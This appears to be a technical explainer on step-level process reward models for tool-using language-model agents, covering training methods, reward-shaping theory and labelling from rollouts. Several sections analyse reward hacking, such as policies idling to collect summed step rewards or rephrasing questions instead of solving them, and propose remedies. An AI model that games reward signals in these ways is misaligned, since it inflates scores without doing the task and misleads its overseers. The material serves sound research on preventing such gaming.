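# Step-level process reward models for tool-using agents and how policies game them

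## What a process reward model for an agent is

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step a language model takes toward a result, whereas an outcome reward is a single score for the finished result. Researchers first built PRMs for written solutions to mathematics problems, where a step is roughly a line of working. They now also build them for agents, which are language models that work on a task over several rounds and use tools such as web searches, database queries or payment systems. Developers use the scores to pick better actions while an agent runs and to train the language model behind it. In both cases the score is a proxy for whether the step helps to complete the task, which is harder to observe. Training can therefore produce reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the steps' actual usefulness stays the same or falls.

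### A refund in four steps

Suppose, for example, that a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has tools for retrieving orders, retrieving the shop's refund rules and issuing refunds. A good attempt goes like this.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | One kettle, £40, delivered nine days ago, paid by card |
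| 2 | Checks the refund rules | Full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery |
| 3 | Issues a refund of £40 to the card | Confirmation of the payment |
| 4 | Tells the customer that the money is on its way | The customer ends the conversation |

Each row is one *step*: a turn of the agent, made up of its reasoning text, the tool call or message it produces, and what comes back. The four rows together are a *trajectory*, the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. A *prefix* is the part of the trajectory up to and including the step that needs a score, so the prefix for the refund in step 3 consists of steps 1 to 3. The *policy* is the language model that chooses the actions. (The term comes from reinforcement learning and has nothing to do with the shop's rules on refunds.)

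An outcome reward for this task would be 1 if the right sum reached the right card and the customer got a true answer, and 0 otherwise. A PRM is trained to score individual steps, so it produces four scores, one for each row. *Step critic* is a wider term that covers both PRMs and general-purpose language models that are only prompted to judge steps.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes the same loop in reinforcement learning notation. The state *s* is the history of observations and actions so far, the action *a* is the agent's next output, and the policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each possible action in that state. Each action is a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model generates one at a time. An agent therefore makes decisions at two levels, tokens within a turn and turns within a task, whereas the usual methods of training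 language models on human feedback deal with a single turn.

### Why one reward at the end is a weak signal

Suppose in another attempt the agent looks up the order correctly, skips the refund rules, and pays out for a kettle that arrived two months ago. The whole trajectory gets an outcome reward of 0, which doesn't show which step was at fault, so training on it discourages the correct look-up along with the careless payment. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, training will separate the look-up from the payment, because look-ups also occur in successful trajectories, but the number of attempts needed grows with the number of steps that could have been responsible.

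In practice, failed attempts can contain many good steps, and successful ones some bad steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for every step in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. A quarter of these came from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations much like the refund case. Failed attempts there had 15.8 agent steps on average, and the annotators judged 47.3% of those steps correct. In the successful attempts, they judged 8.0% of the steps incorrect or harmful. An outcome reward would have discouraged the correct steps in the failed attempts and encouraged the bad steps in the successful ones.

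### Choosing actions and training the policy

The simplest use of step scores at run time is *best-of-N*, which samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. An agent can do this at every turn. After the order look-up, one candidate might check the refund rules and another might pay the refund at once. A good critic scores the check higher, so the agent carries out only that action. The critic has to score each action before the tool returns anything, so it can't use the right-hand column of the table. Choudhury tried this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a small policy of 3 billion parameters. After one round of training, the policy completed 73.9% of games outside its training distribution on its own, and 84.3% when a PRM picked each action from 16 candidates. After three rounds, the gap had narrowed, with success rates of 88.1% and 91.0%.

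Best-of-N also works on complete trajectories, using an *aggregation rule* to combine each trajectory's step scores into one number. The rule can take their sum, mean, product or minimum, or use only the last score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that draws mostly on mathematics, cites experiments in which the best rule depended on the PRM's design. A more basic obstacle for agents is that running a trajectory can have lasting effects, such as issuing a refund. Selecting among whole trajectories therefore requires a simulation or another environment that can be reset.

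Step-level search lies between the two. A beam search keeps several partial trajectories open, extends each by a step, and drops those with low scores. Choudhury considers it impractical for agents because nobody can list in advance the states that an action may lead to, but Liu and colleagues list several agent systems that search this way. The disagreement probably depends on the environment, since a searcher can go back to an earlier point and try again in a text game but not in a live payment system.

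The other use of a PRM is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy attempts tasks and each update raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected. With an outcome reward, every step but the last earns zero. A PRM fills in the intermediate rewards, and many developers add the two rewards together. According to Liu and colleagues, PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selecting among candidates in multi-step reasoning, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

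### Value, advantage and the training methods

The *value* of a point in a trajectory is the expected final reward from there onward if a given policy continues. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, and no discount for later rewards, it equals the probability of success. Reinforcement learning distinguishes V(*s*), the value before the next action, from Q(*s*, *a*), the value once the agent has taken action *a*. The difference is the action's *advantage*, or the *progress* it brings about:

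A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the order look-up the refund agent's policy checks the rules 40% of the time and pays immediately the other 60%. Checking leads to success in 90% of cases and paying immediately in 40%. The value after the look-up is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, so checking the rules has an advantage of +0.3 and paying immediately has an advantage of −0.2. The same check would have a lower value under a policy that got the payment wrong even after reading the rules carefully. Choudhury defines the PRM for an agent as an estimate of Q. Other PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, which is different from whether it makes success more likely.

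Updates to the policy need some restraint. The common device is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is an earlier version of the policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. In Choudhury's method π_ref is the policy from the previous round of training. The PRM learned from that policy's trajectories, and its scores become less accurate as the new policy drifts towards behaviour that those trajectories did not contain.

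*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits the size of each update in another way. It multiplies an action's estimated advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that interval. With ε at 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one update does not improve the objective further. PPO usually gets its advantages from a second network that learns to predict value (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026).

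*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without that second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the work that introduced it, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and compared them with one another. From each answer's reward GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of four refund attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every token in a failed one gets −1. The credit assignment problem therefore returns, since even a correct order look-up gets −1 if the attempt fails. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

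GRPO has a variant that uses step scores. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. A token in step 2 of the refund trajectory would receive the sum of the normalised scores for steps 2, 3 and 4. In *DeepSeekMath*, this variant did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks, with a policy of 1.3 billion parameters.

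### Origins in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and treated each line of reasoning as an action of the policy, a framing that later work on agents adopted. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

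The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers. Without reward models, policies that learned from worked human solutions got 22.3% of answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for policies that learned from final answers alone. The gap in reasoning errors was larger. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step under the best method that trained directly against final answers, compared with 3.8% under a method that trained against the PRM. Using a reward model trained only on outcome labels reduced the figure to 5.5%. That model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

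In 2023 Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, and found a clear advantage for process supervision. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. They also released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. It is about eighty times the size of the earlier collection, and either the scale or the harder problems may explain why the results differ. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the labels are incorrect. Labelling on this scale is also expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that step labels now come mostly from either people or sampled continuations. Labels from sampled continuations, called *rollout labels*, count how often the task succeeds when a policy carries on from a given step. A *judge label* comes from a language model that reads the trajectory.

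### What changes when steps call tools

Choudhury's main distinction between mathematical reasoning and agent tasks is how the state changes after each step. In mathematical reasoning, the transition is deterministic and known, since writing a line of algebra only adds that line to the page. An agent works in an environment whose responses are partly random and not known in advance. For example, the refund tool may time out, or the customer may mention halfway through that the kettle was a gift and that someone else paid for it. The same action can therefore be followed by success on one attempt and failure on another, so a single attempt is weak evidence about how good the action was.

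An agent's mistakes also do more harm. A solver who makes a mistake in a proof can often go back and try another approach. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file, which the agent can't undo by reasoning better in its next turn. The same is true of a refund to the wrong card. A critic that detects the error one step late may still be useful for training even if it can't prevent the payment.

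*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single agent action, unlike that of a line of mathematics, is not clear-cut, and that developers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. Some of the difficulty comes from rules and from people. In one trajectory that Fan and colleagues examined, the agent accepted a user's claim without calling the tool that would have verified it. The fault in such a step is an omission, with nothing false on its face, so recognising it requires knowing what the agent should have checked.

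Exploration raises the opposite problem, because a step can be reasonable without advancing the task. If the refund agent searches for the order under the customer's email address and finds no match, it has used a turn but learned that the order is under another address. Fan and colleagues therefore label a step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no effect, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. For example, opening a valid web address that returns an error page is labeled 0, and repeating a failed action without any real change of approach is labeled −1.

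They also had to change how steps after a mistake are labeled. In math, the convention is to count every step after the first error as incorrect. This suits agents badly, because an agent can notice a problem and repair it, or go on to a part of the task that the error doesn't affect. In their scheme, the −1 carries over only to later steps that depend on the error, and it stops once the agent corrects it. If the refund agent pays back the wrong order, its message to the customer also gets −1. If it then notices the mistake and acts correctly to reverse the payment, that step gets +1.

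## Formal results: what a step score measures and when rewarding it misleads

Fan and colleagues asked annotators whether each agent step was sound, while Choudhury trained a PRM to predict how often the task succeeds after a step. Developers call both numbers step scores, but a policy can learn different behavior from each. Correctness is a property of the step itself, such as whether a claim is true or a tool call follows the rules. Value and progress depend on the chance that the task will succeed.

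### Three steps from the same point

Suppose a model is partway through a problem and its policy would succeed from that point 20% of the time, so the state has a value of 0.2. The table gives invented numbers for three possible next steps.

| Next step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a known fact | Yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Makes a lucky guess without support | No | 0.6 | +0.4 |
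| Starts a sound route that the policy seldom finishes | Yes | 0.1 | −0.1 |

(The numbers fit together if the policy restates the fact 50% of the time, guesses 10% of the time and takes the hard route 40% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2.)

A correctness score ranks the restatement and the hard route equally, above the guess, while a value score ranks the guess first and the hard route last. For an agent, the guess might be assuming that an order qualifies for a refund because most orders do. The hard route might be asking for a photograph of the damage when the agent often misreads photographs. The hard route has a low value because the agent is bad at it, so training on value steers the agent away from sound methods it hasn't yet learned.

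Progress ranks these three steps in the same order as value, because all three start from the same state and so have the same 0.2 subtracted from their values. The rankings can differ when the steps start from different states. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from beam search in which one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. The zero point also matters, because a value score gives the restatement 0.2 and a progress score gives it 0.

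Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained one model to produce correctness and value as separate outputs. They worked only with mathematics. A language model labelled each step as correct or not, and the value label was the share of eight sampled continuations that reached the right answer. At run time they combined the two:

f = g + β · h

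Here g summarises the correctness of the steps so far, h is the estimated chance of success, and β sets the weight of the second term. If every earlier step was correct and g is the product of the correctness scores, the lucky guess in the table ranks last when β is below 2 and ranks above the hard route when β is larger.

In a preliminary test, a model trained only on correctness was better at spotting errors early in a solution, and one trained only on value was better later. The combined model outperformed both throughout. When choosing among 512 solutions to problems from outside its training data, it picked a correct one 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the correctness model and 46.5% for a value model. This modest gain suggests that each signal adds information the other lacks.

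### Whose success counts as progress

Value and progress depend on which policy continues after the step. The obvious choice is the policy in training, but Setlur and colleagues argue against it. In their experiments on mathematics problems they combined progress with the outcome reward, so that each step effectively earns

Q^π(*s*, *a*) + α · A^μ(*s*, *a*)

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the progress term. The other policy, μ, is a *prover*, which continues from each step only to measure progress. If μ is the same as π, the second term adds no information. Policy-gradient training already compares each action with the average at its state, so A^π pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward does.

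A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can finish the problem from almost anywhere and its success rate hardly changes from step to step. Setlur and colleagues study provers that make K attempts and succeed if any attempt does, which turns a success rate of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Applying that formula to the three steps above gives these progress scores:

| Attempts by the prover | Value at the start | Restatement | Lucky guess | Hard route |
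|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

A prover with four attempts separates the best and worst steps more clearly than a prover with one, while a prover with 32 barely separates them. In beam searches with a 2-billion-parameter policy, provers with four attempts did better than those with two or 32. A prover can be weaker than the policy. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the larger model itself. Setlur and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's actions, and falls when the prover's advantages conflict with the policy's own.

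In reinforcement learning, adding a reward for progress raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. When a strong prover's raw values were used as rewards, the trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover's success rate stays close to 1 after a rephrasing, so the raw value gives that step nearly the maximum reward.

Applying these results to agents takes some care. In mathematics, progress is the difference between two successive values. With tools, that difference also includes luck, since a time-out may lower the value even though the call was right. The advantage averages over the tool's possible responses, whereas a single before-and-after comparison penalises the policy for the tool's failure.

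### Bonuses that cancel

Rewarding steps that don't lead to the goal is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

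Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Their method, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The same policies are optimal with and without this bonus. The potential can be any function of the state, even an inaccurate one. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling could make a suboptimal policy look best.

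Klassen states the theorem for environments with finitely many states and actions and fixed transition probabilities. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and the potential of that state must be zero.

The proof for a trajectory of N steps takes one line. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the total reward with the bonuses included:

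Σ γ^i [r_i + γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i)] = Σ γ^i r_i + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

where both sums run from i = 0 to N − 1. Each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy, but the last depends on where the agent ends up.

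Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first, which has no reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops removes the problem. This rule also applies when a step limit cuts a trajectory short, which matters for agents because most of their environments cap the number of turns.

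A value model is a natural source of potentials. Klassen notes that using the optimal value function as Φ would bring every state's optimal value to zero and so make learning easy. An agent's state includes its history, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of visited states.

When a PRM scores a tool call before the tool responds, the score depends on the action as well as the state. With such a potential, the bonuses no longer preserve the ranking of actions, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must correct for this when it chooses an action. Developers also retrain PRMs as the policy changes, but the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework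 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Grześ, changing potentials are also acceptable under fairly mild conditions.

### What happens when raw values add up

Suppose a developer skips the subtraction and adds each step's raw value to the outcome reward, without discounting. The policy starts in a state with value 0.5. It can finish the task in three steps with values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, or idle at 0.5 for ten steps until it runs out of turns, perhaps by repeatedly looking up the same order.

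| Reward | Finish in three steps | Idle for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome plus raw values | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Outcome plus potential differences, with zero at the end | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With raw values, from the seventh idle step onward, idling earns more reward than finishing. Discounting helps only if it is steep. With γ at 0.9, idling still earns 3.26, compared with 2.75 for finishing. Taking the mean or minimum of the scores, or normalising them within a group, changes the incentive but has its own weaknesses.

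With potential differences, finishing earns bonuses of 0, +0.2 and −0.7, and idling earns nine zeros and then −0.5. In both cases, the total reward is the outcome reward minus the starting potential of 0.5, so finishing is ahead by exactly 1, as it would be without any bonus.

The PRM's score in this example could be correct for the old policy, which might well succeed half the time after one more pointless look-up because it would then attempt the refund. The new policy has learned never to attempt it, so its chance of success is zero. More accurate estimates of the old policy's value wouldn't remove the incentive to idle.

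Exact progress scores are safe to add up because, with a fixed prover and no discounting, they sum on average to the outcome reward minus the prover's success rate at the start, and so favour the same policies as the outcome reward. Learned progress scores don't automatically have this property. If a model that predicts progress directly gives every repeated look-up a spurious +0.05, the policy can keep raising its total score by repeating look-ups. Calculating progress as the difference between the same value model's outputs at consecutive states prevents this, because any error added at one state is subtracted at the next.

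### Choosing the best action at each state

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, also uses raw values but does not reward idling in this way. Its training objective is

π_i = arg max_π E_{s∼D, a∼π} [Q(*s*, *a*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_{i−1})

where D is a set of states from the previous policy's trajectories. Training takes a state from this set, and the policy's action there earns a single score. Scores never accumulate over a trajectory, so extra turns earn nothing extra. At a state of value 0.5, another look-up scores about 0.5, and the policy does better by choosing an action that leads to success 70% of the time.

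This should raise the success rate by a standard argument called policy improvement. Suppose the scores are exact for the old policy, and that at every state the new policy's actions score at least as high on average as the old policy's. Then following the new policy for one turn before returning to the old one can't lower the chance of success. The same reasoning applies at the next state, so a second turn can't lower it either, and so on to the end of the task. Without discounting, an idle turn can score as high as the old policy's average action, because the score assumes the old policy takes over afterwards. The idle turn scores lower with discounting, or if the score falls when few turns remain.

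The argument fails if the scores are inaccurate at states the new policy visits. If every score there is within ε of the true value, picking the top-scoring action can do worse than the old policy by up to 2ε per turn, or 2εH over H turns. For a task of 15 turns and scores accurate to within 0.02, the success rate could in principle fall by 0.6. This is a worst case, but training favors high-scoring actions, whether they are good or the PRM overrates them.

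Choudhury guards against this with the KL penalty, which he relates to *conservative policy iteration*, an earlier method that limits how far each update can move the policy. But small changes compound over a long task. A policy that departs from its predecessor in 5% of turns will do so at least once in 54% of 15-turn trajectories, and it may then face tool responses that the PRM has never scored. In one of Choudhury's training runs, the PRM's scores kept rising after the success rate had begun to fall.

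### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that applies to any pair of reward functions. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

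Two rewards are a hackable pair if switching from π to π′ raises one and lowers the other. For example, switching from finishing to idling raises outcome plus raw values from 3.2 to 5.0 but lowers outcome alone from 1 to 0, so these two rewards are a hackable pair.

An incomplete reward can still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, and whose owner cares equally about three rooms. Rewarding it for only two of them is safe, because a plan that scores higher never cleans fewer rooms overall. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

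Safe simplifications of this kind disappear once policies can act at random. Over all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so outside these two cases some small shift in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because the result covers any set with volume in the space of policies. One such set is all the policies within a small KL distance of a reference policy that gives every action some probability. A KL penalty can therefore limit the damage from a bad proxy but can't make it unhackable.

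This result does not apply to potential-based shaping because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Raw PRM scores do not guarantee this. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

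This result is less informative than it sounds for a learned, noisy PRM. The definition treats misordering two almost identical policies the same as rewarding idling. It also counts policies with low scores and excellent results, which training on the scores is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The policies that one neural network can represent may also form a set without volume. Some unhackable pairs of reward functions exist on such sets, and the theory for them is incomplete.

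The theory also doesn't establish how much noise a PRM can have before a policy learns to exploit it, or how many updates that would take. The shaping theorem doesn't settle either question, because it concerns the optimal policy and training usually stops well short of that. Shaping also preserves any faults in the outcome reward. If the final check accepts an unsupported guess that happens to be right, a policy trained with perfect shaping still has an incentive to guess.

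## Step labels computed from rollouts

Rollout labels estimate how often a policy would succeed from a given point by sampling continuations. They require a way to check the final result, but no human annotators. They take a lot of computing, and they reflect the ability of the model that finishes the task as well as the quality of the step.

### Math-Shepherd

*MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of the method to mathematics. It sampled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and split them into steps. From the end of each step, a language model called the *completer* wrote N endings, and an ending counted as right if its final answer was correct. The paper considered two ways to label a step from these results. The hard label is 1 if any ending is right and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the share of endings that are right. If two of eight endings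 are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step, and trained PRMs on the hard labels. In reinforcement learning, one of these PRMs raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions per problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was too weak for the improved policy, and they suggest repeating the whole cycle.

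### What the same method would cost for an agent

Suppose a developer labels a 20-step agent attempt by running eight rollouts from each step. If every rollout also finishes at step 20, a rollout from step 1 takes 19 more steps, one from step 2 takes 18, and so on, for a total of 190. Eight rollouts from each step therefore take 8 × 190 = 1,520 further agent steps, as many as 76 complete attempts. This number grows roughly with the square of the attempt's length, from 80 for a five-step attempt to 6,240 for a 40-step attempt.

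The environment also has to return to each midpoint, 152 times in this example. This is trivial in mathematics, because the prefix is text that the completer can reread. The refund agent's prefix includes the state of the shop's database and of the conversation with the customer. If the environment can't save and restore its state, the developer has to replay the recorded actions, which adds another 1,520 tool calls. A customer simulated by a language model may still answer differently the second time. In a live payment system, replaying the actions would send real money again.

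Agent researchers have mostly avoided running rollouts from every intermediate step. They run whole attempts from the start, start rollouts only from the first few steps, or use the PRM's own predictions instead of rollouts.

### Grouping whole attempts

Choudhury starts every attempt at the beginning of the task. Each round of his method, AgentPRM, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy on the training tasks, several times per task.
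2. Group the attempts that pass through an identical history and then take an identical action. The average of their discounted outcomes is the label for that action.
3. Train the PRM to predict the labels.
4. Train the policy to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, then start again with the new policy.

When the only reward comes at the end, the label in the second stage is

Q̂(*s*, *a*) = (1/n) Σ γ^{d_j} r_j

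where n is the number of attempts in the group, r_j is the outcome of attempt j, and d_j is the number of turns it still had to go. Choudhury then rescales the labels to lie between 0 and 1. The PRM learns them by minimising the soft cross-entropy

−[Q̂ log q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − q)]

where q is its own score. For a single label this is lowest when q equals Q̂, and over many similar steps it is lowest at the average of their labels. In the fourth stage, the policy proposes two actions at the same state, the PRM ranks them, and training makes the better one more likely. This procedure is called online direct preference optimisation.

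Grouping helps only if attempts share exactly the same history, which for an agent includes every earlier message and tool response. If only one attempt passes through a history, n is 1 and the label is that attempt's discounted outcome. With γ at 0.9, the four steps of a successful refund would get 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, and all four steps of a failed one would get 0. A correct order look-up in a failed attempt therefore gets the same label as the mistake that followed it, which is the problem step labels were supposed to solve.

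Many states seem to occur only once across the rollouts. Choudhury also tried training the PRM on pairs of actions from the same state, and had to discard every state seen only once. He reports that this left far fewer states, although the resulting PRM performed about as well.

Much of the averaging must therefore happen inside the PRM. Order look-ups appear in both successful and failed attempts, so a network that treats them alike will give them an intermediate score. This works when similar histories deserve similar scores, but less well when the right score depends on a small detail, such as whether the kettle arrived 29 or 31 days ago.

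Choudhury's ALFWorld test used 134 games with a limit of 30 actions each. The PRM, like the policy, had 3 billion parameters.

| Rounds of training | Success, policy alone | Success, best of 16 actions per turn | Average actions, policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

The overall rise is large, but the third round gained only three games, which could be chance. The second round improved the policy alone the most, and did so sooner. Choudhury suggests that the second PRM had more successful attempts to learn from.

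It is less clear how much data this took. Choudhury gives the number of attempts per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another, alongside the same success rates. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 3,257 training games, each game would get about 3 or about 21, and histories are much more likely to repeat with 21.

In a separate test with 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered, and Choudhury blames noise in the PRM. (He also used 10,000 attempts in the run where PRM scores kept rising as success fell.) Training became steadier when he changed the label to

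(1 − α) Q^π(*s*, *a*) + α A^μ(*s*, *a*)

with α at 0.5. Here μ is a fixed reference policy with a success rate of 65%, whose advantages he estimated from 70,000 attempts. The trained policy reached 82%. This shows that better estimates can help, but the steadier run also drew on far more data.

### Searching a tree

A tree search returns to only some of the intermediate points in a rollout. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy trained on expert trajectories, runs it on each training task, then goes back to earlier points and tries other actions, so that the attempts form a tree. To save computing, it branches only during the first three to five steps. It also stops expanding the remaining points along a branch that ended with no reward.

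Labels pass backwards from the ends of the branches:

Q(*s*, *a*) = r + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

The maximum covers the actions *a′* that the search tried in the next state *s′*. Suppose the search tries three actions after the order look-up, and only one leads to a correct refund. Without discounting, averaging would give the look-up 0.33, while the maximum gives it 1. Using the maximum is reasonable if a PRM will later help the agent pick the best action at every turn.

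Taking the maximum can also give a step a high label because of one lucky continuation. If each of five continuations has a 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 67% of the time. With outcomes of 0 or 1 and no discounting, the maximum is Math-Shepherd's hard rule applied to a tree. The pruning can cause the opposite error, because a sound step may keep a label of 0 after one unlucky failure.

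Lin and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and SciWorld (a text game about science experiments). The table gives average rewards out of 100, using unseen test tasks for ALFWorld and SciWorld. The best-of-six column comes from sampling six whole trajectories and keeping the one with the highest true outcome.

| Environment | Policy alone | Best of six by true outcome | Guided by step scores |
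|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| SciWorld | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

Using step scores worked better than selecting by the true outcome, probably because step scores can steer an attempt before it goes wrong. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues computed three kinds of label from the same trees and used each to select new training data for the policy. The maximum worked best, followed by averages, which did slightly better than copying the final outcome to every step. The whole procedure took one or two days for WebShop and four or five days for each of the other environments, on four or eight GPUs.

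### Learning from the PRM's own later scores

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shares its name with Choudhury's method but is a different method. It treats the PRM's scores later in an attempt as evidence about the earlier steps, so it needs neither midpoints nor repeated histories. If the PRM's score rises from 0.5 after the order look-up to 0.8 after the rules check, the method adds part of that rise to the look-up's label. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *temporal-difference* learning.

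Written out without discounting, and with the outcome as the last step's score, the label for step t is

(1 − λ) [M_t + λM_{t+1} + … + λ^{n−1}M_{t+n−1}] + λ^n R

where M is the PRM's current score for a step, n is the number of steps left and R is the outcome. Xi and colleagues set λ at 0.95. In a six-turn WebShop attempt, the outcome then makes up 77% of the first step's label. In a 20-turn attempt it makes up 38%, and the PRM's own scores supply the rest, along with any errors they contain.

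A second training term pushes the change in score between consecutive steps to match the change in their labels. The term is meant to capture progress, but its derivation assumes that actions have predictable effects, and the effects of tools are often unpredictable.

Xi and colleagues compared these labels with Math-Shepherd's hard rule, using 16 rollouts per step. They then used each PRM to guide a beam search by a 3-billion-parameter policy. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions.

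| Task | Tokens sampled for rollout labels, relative to temporal-difference labels | Score with rollout labels | Score with temporal-difference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5× | 70.1 | 73.4 |

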